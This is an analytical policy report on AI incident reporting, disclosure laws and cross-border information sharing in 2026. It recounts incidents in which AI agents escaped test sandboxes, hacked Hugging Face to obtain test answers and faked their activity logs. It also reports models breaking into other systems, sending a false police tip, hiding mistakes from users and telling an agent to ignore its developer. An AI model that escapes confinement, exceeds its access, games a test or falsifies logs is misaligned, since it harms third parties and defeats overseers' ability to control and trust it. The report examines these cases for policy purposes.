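None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called on Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears".

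The Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply on 9 September, translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use. It said that American companies also distil Chinese models extensively, and that Washington was using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but offered intergovernmental talks on AI risks. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

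The ministry's complaint about double standards is only partly justified. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an American company can learn from those without opening a false account. The ministry's only response to the alleged fraudulent accounts was to complain that American user agreements contain unfair geographical restrictions. Beijing and Washington therefore disagree about whether there was an attack, which makes it hard to imagine Chinese developers joining this exchange.

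### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them by itself. The company gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The project started with about 50 partners, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them.

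Partners scan their own code and can repair what they find without telling anyone else. Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Its staff and six outside security firms check the findings, and the company sends the maintainers a detailed report. Each flaw normally stays private for 90 days or until a fix is available. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, that could be used to forge the certificate of a bank's website. The developers had fixed the flaw by late May, but the technical details were still secret.

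Anthropic decides who may join Project Glasswing. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They are in about 15 countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic declined to identify the organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). However, the Financial Times reported that they include Samsung and NATO, as cited in 9to5Mac's *Project Glasswing is growing ahead of Mythos-class model releases*.

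Maintainers can receive reports even if they are not partners or American. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl from Sweden, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November. This is about as direct as international sharing gets for a small project. A foreign government that runs the software will usually learn of a flaw later, when the project releases a fix or a CVE record appears.

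AI finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company therefore launched OSS Scanner, which periodically scans projects for free if they ask. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted all the reports in bulk.

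Sending unchecked reports speeds up the warning but leaves much of the checking to the recipient. Of 34 published reports about curl, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine. That rate appears to come from findings that people had reviewed, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the curl results, but maintainers who opt for unchecked reports shouldn't expect a similar rate.

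The curl figures and the 94.2 per cent appear in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the most critical account of the project. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's update of 2 November and only 217 marked as fixed. This comparison is too harsh, since maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. In June they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6 per cent, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. By November they had patched roughly 4 per cent of about 5,100. Anthropic's figures may also be out of date, because VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that credit the company, but the backlog is growing.

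VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number may instead be low because the fixes arrived in time.

Anthropic had marked another 1,654 findings as duplicates by November. The US government now runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which is voluntary to join and meant to reduce such duplication. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would use it to share flaws found by AI and avoid repeating each other's work. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes flaws on through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

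### The planned AI-ISAC

Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed a broader body, an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry such as water or finance. AI companies would probably use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, banks and power companies.

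The centre doesn't appear to have opened. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, said that a memo with several options was still circulating within the government and that he knew of no timeline (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). CISA's position has also become less certain because the White House left it out of a new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

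IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre is unnecessary. It says that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and the ISACs of different industries pass warnings to each other through a national council. The government could already use these channels to share any intelligence it has about AI threats.

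The IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in keeping this work, but its argument is convincing for attacks made with AI. A bank that receives a fraudulent email needs much the same warning whether or not a chatbot wrote it, and its industry's ISAC knows best what the bank should do. The argument is weaker for attacks on models and for agents that act without instructions, because a few developers hold the most useful evidence and a bank can do little with a report about distillation.

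Andersen said in February that he wanted to get the AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) right so that the industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group", but the industry already had one, the Frontier Model Forum. An AI-ISAC would add the most if it admitted developers outside the Forum and let infrastructure operators hear from all the developers.

### CISA's AI playbook

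Until such a centre exists, American companies can use the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. The JCDC, or Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is the agency's partnership with companies and other governments. A partner that discovers an attack on an AI system, or a vulnerability in one, can voluntarily send the details to CISA. The playbook explains how to share this information, what protections apply to it and what the agency does after receiving it. CISA asks partners to build these steps into their incident response plans.

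The playbook is supposed to bring together international partners, among others, so a warning from a company in California can in principle reach a government elsewhere. In its announcement, CISA promises to collaborate with these partners, but not to notify them of any particular kind of incident or within any set time. In the Medicare case, going through CISA to its Australian counterpart might have been faster than writing to an inbox that staff checked once a day. But the playbook is voluntary, so OpenAI had no duty to use it.

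## What developers must report to governments, and what they reported in 2026

A government can warn others only about threats it knows of, and CISA's playbook lets companies decide what to tell the agency. After an attack by an AI agent, the developer's records contain the best evidence of whose agent it was and what it had been told to do. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who leads an AI and cybersecurity practice, says in the International Bar Association's *‘Rogue’ agent incidents heighten calls for greater oversight* that the institutions responsible for safety lack "the awareness of what's happening inside these models".

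Companies cannot choose whether to report events covered by incident reporting laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions uses for these reports besides warnings, including finding new kinds of risk, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risks. But current laws cover a narrow range of events, mostly deaths, injuries, very large losses and forbidden content. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to steal the answers to a test may cause none of these.

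### Duties in force and duties to come

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

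The Act doesn't specify how many days "undue delay" means, but a voluntary code of practice does. Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, signed the code, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, signatories promise to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents they don't yet know about, for example by following press reports and giving outsiders a way to contact them.

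California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to US$1 million per violation. OpenAI was spending more than that every two days in October to search its old training runs. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will apply from the start of 2027. They give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.

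China's rules mainly cover content. If a service generates unlawful content, the provider must remove it, adjust the model and tell the authorities. The Future of Life Institute points out that this requirement isn't directly tied to catastrophic risks. An agent that breaks into a foreign server without producing unlawful text or images would therefore not obviously trigger a report.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
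|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed |
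| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": certain actual harms, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State authorities | No, from 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State authorities | No, from 2027 |
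| China, generative AI measures, Article 14 | Unlawful AI-generated content; misuse by users | Promptly | Relevant authorities | Yes |
| China, deep-synthesis provisions | Illegal or harmful synthetic content | "Timely" | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Yes |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident undefined or vague, and that companies have complained about this. None of the rules requires a report to go directly to the government of another country whose systems an agent has entered, unless that country is an EU member.

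California also requires large developers to send, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials could use these summaries to learn about models that nobody outside the company has seen. However, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a duty depends on a risk assessment and there are no minimum requirements for that assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or skip it.

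Some companies have made their own arrangements. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Z.ai's survey answers are self-reported, so they are weak evidence that its arrangements are better than those of the other companies.

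### What Washington asks for

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test, as Fischer and Presta point out. The White House has tried to fill this gap by demanding reports. On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials. Within days, after Anthropic's visa applications came to light, the force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article also noted that the announcement included no sanctions and no stated means of checking compliance.

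According to Hoefer, the force used its first formal meeting to put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael has since spoken of progress on national standards for these reports, according to Reuters. The force has also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

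Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, wants the government to check what companies tell it. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he told CNBC on 12 October that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify the results. This arrangement would help uncover incidents that a developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to report, but it is only an idea so far.

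In guidance published on 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) asked companies to share information about control incidents with a centre at NIST and another at the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The request includes control near misses, which National Law Review defines as events that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. The agencies also want companies to keep the model weights and test environment as far as an investigation needs them, and to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

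This guidance would easily cover a break-in by an agent acting without instructions, whether or not anybody lost money. But companies don't have to follow it, and the force hasn't given an equally clear definition with its own demand, which sounds compulsory. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### The Hugging Face breach

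The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to an environment without internet access.

According to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, the agents then found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that connected their environment to the internet and escaped through it. They inferred that the answers to the test might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July, they carried out about 17,600 hacking actions, obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

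Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose, and it alerted the authorities before anyone had identified the source, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. The company published an account of the attack on 16 July and said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, KQED reported.

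OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the company said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. The public learned the source 12 days after the first recorded action. This was faster than most disclosures in 2026, and it probably helped that the victim had the skill to detect the attack and had already published a partial account.

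OpenAI later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They reported in late August that around 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved but little evidence of whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. Arnold and Llerena listed other questions that July's public disclosures left open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how quickly OpenAI alerted those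 affected.

### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

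Arnold and Llerena had gone through the definition in July. They found that three of its four categories require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage. Hugging Face suffered nothing of the kind. The fourth category covers deception, and an incident has to satisfy all of these conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
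- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The way it happens demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena were less sure about the first. The agents might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs that METR and Redwood described in August make deception more plausible, but that evidence came out after Snow answered.

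The third condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach far from the mass harm that the law is meant to cover, because it caused limited financial loss and no injuries. That makes Snow's answer defensible. The case also shows a basic fault in the definition, since officials would need the developer's records to decide whether the developer must report to them. The Assembly's background paper for the hearing described the duty as covering only deaths, injuries and damage above US$1 billion, omitting the one category that might have applied.

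Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Nobody can test this claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, which may produce more information than SB 53 did.

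*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger law. The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This wording, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the one at the Medicare portal. It wouldn't clearly cover agents that post messages on somebody's wiki or send forms to a government department. It would also require developers only to monitor for such conduct, not to report it.

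### What notice to the EU set in motion

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before the news became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). For OpenAI, this presumably means before its own announcement on 21 July, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The officials expected the companies to send more information and said they might follow up formally.

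Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that escalate in sequence, beginning with a demand for documents. It says that providers face fines for not answering such a demand or for giving misleading information. The powers took effect on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

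The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, while a separate set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had not sent requests to some developers already in close dialogue with the Commission.

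In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. She had convened the AI Office's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, and the office had asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. These subjects closely resemble those raised in August, and it isn't clear whether the companies received new letters. The Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, but it hadn't found a breach of the Act or imposed a sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Some outlets called this an "investigation", which suggests more than a request for information.

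The Act may not have required OpenAI to report the breach, which killed or injured nobody and apparently caused no serious harm to property or critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but those guidelines aren't binding.

There is also some doubt about whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product enters the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the exemption ends when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That is a sensible reading, but lawmakers probably weren't thinking of escaping models when they wrote the Act, and a company could challenge the reading in court.

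*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The notice led to neither, so another company that connected its test environment to the internet through a similar proxy had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish.

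In the German wiki case, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to the site between 11 May and 2 July, according to four researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In early September, after the press had reported the story, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived. If it came only after the press coverage, the legal duty achieved very little, but if it came earlier, officials knew about the incident before the public did. The Commission could settle this by publishing the date.

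### Disclosures that came late

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx. It found that Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems in three cases, and it published these findings on 30 July. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models had got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking, but finding the break-ins this way also means that nobody at the company had noticed them when they happened.

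Hoefer reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and informed the department in early October, and the police complained about a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a deadline of 15 days from discovery, such as California's, would hardly have shortened the delay. In the Medicare case, the same deadline would have cut OpenAI's delay roughly in half.

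Google's delay is harder to excuse. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed the hacks only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

OpenAI told Reuters that it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported this explanation in September, when OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and publishing cases of misalignment. The first six reports included models that hid mistakes from users and one that told an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions. The company said the six did not cover every case it knew about. It had acknowledged some incidents, including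 an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others made them public.

Manifold Security has tried to measure how long such disclosures take. As of 30 October, its list contained 59 publicly reported incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to a disclosure was 70 days. Only 12 per cent of the incidents (about seven) came with the exact model and version, and 24 per cent (about 14) with a full account of the root cause.

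Manifold sells security products for AI, so it benefits if companies worry about rogue agents and poor disclosure. Its list also omits any incident that a company has kept secret. A recent incident can appear only if somebody disclosed it quickly, which lowers the median delay. But when a developer searches its old records and publishes everything at once, it adds a batch of long delays, even if it reported each case soon after finding it.

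The 70 days therefore include both the time a company took to notice an incident and the time it then waited before disclosing it. The count also ends at public disclosure, and a government may have been told earlier, as the Commission was in July. For both reasons, the figure can't be used to work out how many companies would have missed a legal deadline. The finding about missing details is more useful here, because another developer or a foreign agency can do little with a warning that doesn't identify the model or explain what went wrong.

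### Wider triggers and outside investigators

In September, GovAI published seven recommendations that respond to many of these failures. They would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would then have to report incidents like the Hugging Face breach even without proof of deception. They would also have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, which would have helped Hugging Face during the days when it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

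GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The inquiry by METR and Redwood shows the value of such investigations, but also the problem with leaving them to the company, because OpenAI agreed the scope with the investigators. After an investigation, the developer would have to plan fixes, somebody would check that it made them, and the rest of the industry would hear the lessons. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trialling safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for what they disclose.

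Industry has reasons to prefer narrow reporting triggers and more time. The Frontier Model Forum wants "timely notification of actionable information" to reach the right people. Too many reports could bury the important ones, and a report written in a hurry may be wrong. Executives outside the AI laboratories also see a case for allowing some time. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was far too long, but that the right period depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix the vulnerability. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, argued that a company may have to contact the people who use its software before it tells the public.

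Nelson's argument is about public disclosure, so it doesn't justify delaying a report to a government if officials can keep it confidential. The danger of too many reports deserves more attention. Manifold's list averages about four incidents a month across the whole industry, which a small office could easily read. Requiring developers to report near misses would produce many more. By October, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents. Even that volume seems manageable if the first report is short and officials can ask for details on the cases that matter.

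Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of repairs, and a longer account once the company has resolved the incident or officials ask for one. Lawmakers could require short notices for a wide range of incidents, since these take little work to send, and keep longer reports for a narrower range. Arnold and Llerena accept that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, don't need an urgent full report. For minor cases, companies could combine and anonymise their findings.

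This arrangement answers most of the industry's objections, but it needs a regulator that can adjust the categories, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine two years later. It also needs a recipient that can act on the reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report that took resources to gather is of little use to a state agency with limited authority. They want such agencies to pass information to the federal government and, in selected cases, to close allies.

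## Sharing between allied governments

Once a government has a developer's report, its allies may need the same information, which can reach them by two routes. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies have exchanged secret findings for decades and sometimes publish joint warnings, but they share information about threats with only a few trusted countries. AI security institutes, none of which existed before 2023, work together on testing models. Their network has more members, but they mostly share methods.

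### From a secret finding to a public warning

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Suppose a British agency intercepts messages in which hackers explain how they used an AI agent to get into a power company's network. The following steps would be typical. The agency keeps its report secret, because publishing it would reveal that someone is reading the hackers' messages. It can show the report to its partners on condition that they ask before passing it on, and they check their own records for the same technique. Analysts then write a version that leaves out the source and keeps what defenders can use, such as the technique, the indicators and the countermeasures. Each agency clears the text and they publish it together, so readers can't easily tell which country made the discovery.

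The power company eventually gets a warning that its staff can read without a security clearance, but the process takes time and removes detail. Failing to share can also do harm, although Byman (2025) concedes that the harm is hard to measure. He argues that allies may be slow to recognise a danger, plan for a crisis using different assessments, or divide work so poorly that they leave gaps in some places and duplicate effort in others.

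On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint warning about frontier AI. Six officials signed it, two from the United States (for CISA and the NSA) and one from each of the other four countries. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack.

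The three-page statement cites no evidence for its claims. It doesn't name a model, describe an attack or include any indicators. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether its forecast is based on intercepted messages, secret tests or the published evaluations everyone else had read.

The forecast is also hard to check, because it is unclear what was supposed to happen within months. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, reported for CNN that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away, but the agencies' own wording is less definite. The Hugging Face breach in July seems to fit the warning, except that the agencies were writing about malicious attackers and nobody had told the AI agents in that breach to attack.

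The agencies asked organisations to do five practical things:

- remove unnecessary access to systems and connections to outside networks
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse the response to an incident, on the assumption that breaches will occur

They admitted that none of these measures was new. That makes the lack of evidence less of a problem, because the measures are worth taking against ordinary hackers even if the forecast is wrong. The statement is less useful to small firms, because it tells boards and executives to give their "cyber leaders" authority and resources, and many small firms have no such person. Olivia Shen, a national security expert at the University of Sydney, told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses that had underinvested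 would be "like sitting ducks".

Stephanie Crowe, the head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, signed the warning three days after the Medicare break-in, which nobody had yet noticed. The first of the five measures was the right one for that portal, but the general warning evidently did not lead anyone to find the hole. The portal was still online when OpenAI emailed a specific warning in September, which led staff to close the hole within days.

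Agencies can publish much more detail when they want to. NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists both the June statement and the September advisory on distillation, in which American agencies named companies and models. No other Five Eyes country signed the advisory, perhaps because the alleged victims were American companies and there was no reason to ask. Allied reviewers might still have caught the errors in the advisory's dates.

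Britain and Canada have since tried to connect the agencies' channel with the institutes' work. In October they renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. They promised to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the joint text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. They also plan to coordinate evaluations and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, and they may swap staff. Connecting the agencies and institutes is sensible because the institutes' experts can explain why a model behaved as it did, and the agencies can send the explanation securely. The two governments don't specify in the text which events they will report to each other, or how quickly.

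### The network of AI security institutes

The institutes' joint body began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. New Zealand belongs to Five Eyes but not to the network. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America.

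Members agreed on the new name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited the US government, which had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the US change as a pivot away from "safety".

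The network has carried out at least three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea |
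| Published July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, with Australia, Canada, the EU and others |

The 2024 pilot shows why governments need to agree on methods before they can compare results. Its three tests measured ordinary skills such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. The teams met weekly and, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recorded every choice that might affect a score. One was how much randomness to allow. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, while at higher settings it may answer the same question differently each time. Another was the maximum answer length, because a model that reasons at length can lose marks if the software cuts it off before the conclusion. The teams also ran the tests on two software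 platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in their methods had affected the results.

The same problem would arise when governments share findings about a threat. If the British institute found that a model completed a simulated attack in a third of its attempts and the Japanese institute found that it never did, officials would need to know whether the model had changed or the two teams had set up the test differently. Without knowing this, they might ignore a real danger or raise a false alarm.

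The language exercise was more directly connected to security, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and an American developer with few Swahili-speaking testers might not notice. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Kenya among the participants but not the United States. The exercise on agents was the most closely related to the incidents of 2026. It aimed to develop better shared methods for testing agents, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). All three exercises mainly produced knowledge about testing rather than warnings about particular models.

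The network's mandate is similar. The AI Security Institute says the network has refocused on the science of evaluation, to build internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. That aim doesn't include reporting incidents. If the French institute learned that an American AI agent had entered a Japanese ministry's server, it could call its colleagues in Tokyo, but the network wouldn't require it to, and the Japanese institute might not be the right office to call. Even within Australia, news of the Medicare breach was slow to reach the national institute.

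Some bilateral agreements go somewhat further. In 2024 the American and British institutes signed a memorandum that provides for sharing information and exchanging staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The British institute also has an agreement with its Australian counterpart, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. These agreements give officials direct contacts abroad.

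### Budgets and access to models

The British institute received £240 million from its government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, while CAISI gets US$10 million a year, according to *The UK has already built the watchdog*, a column in the newspaper Mint. On these figures, the British annual budget is more than six times as large. The columnist was arguing for the British institute, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

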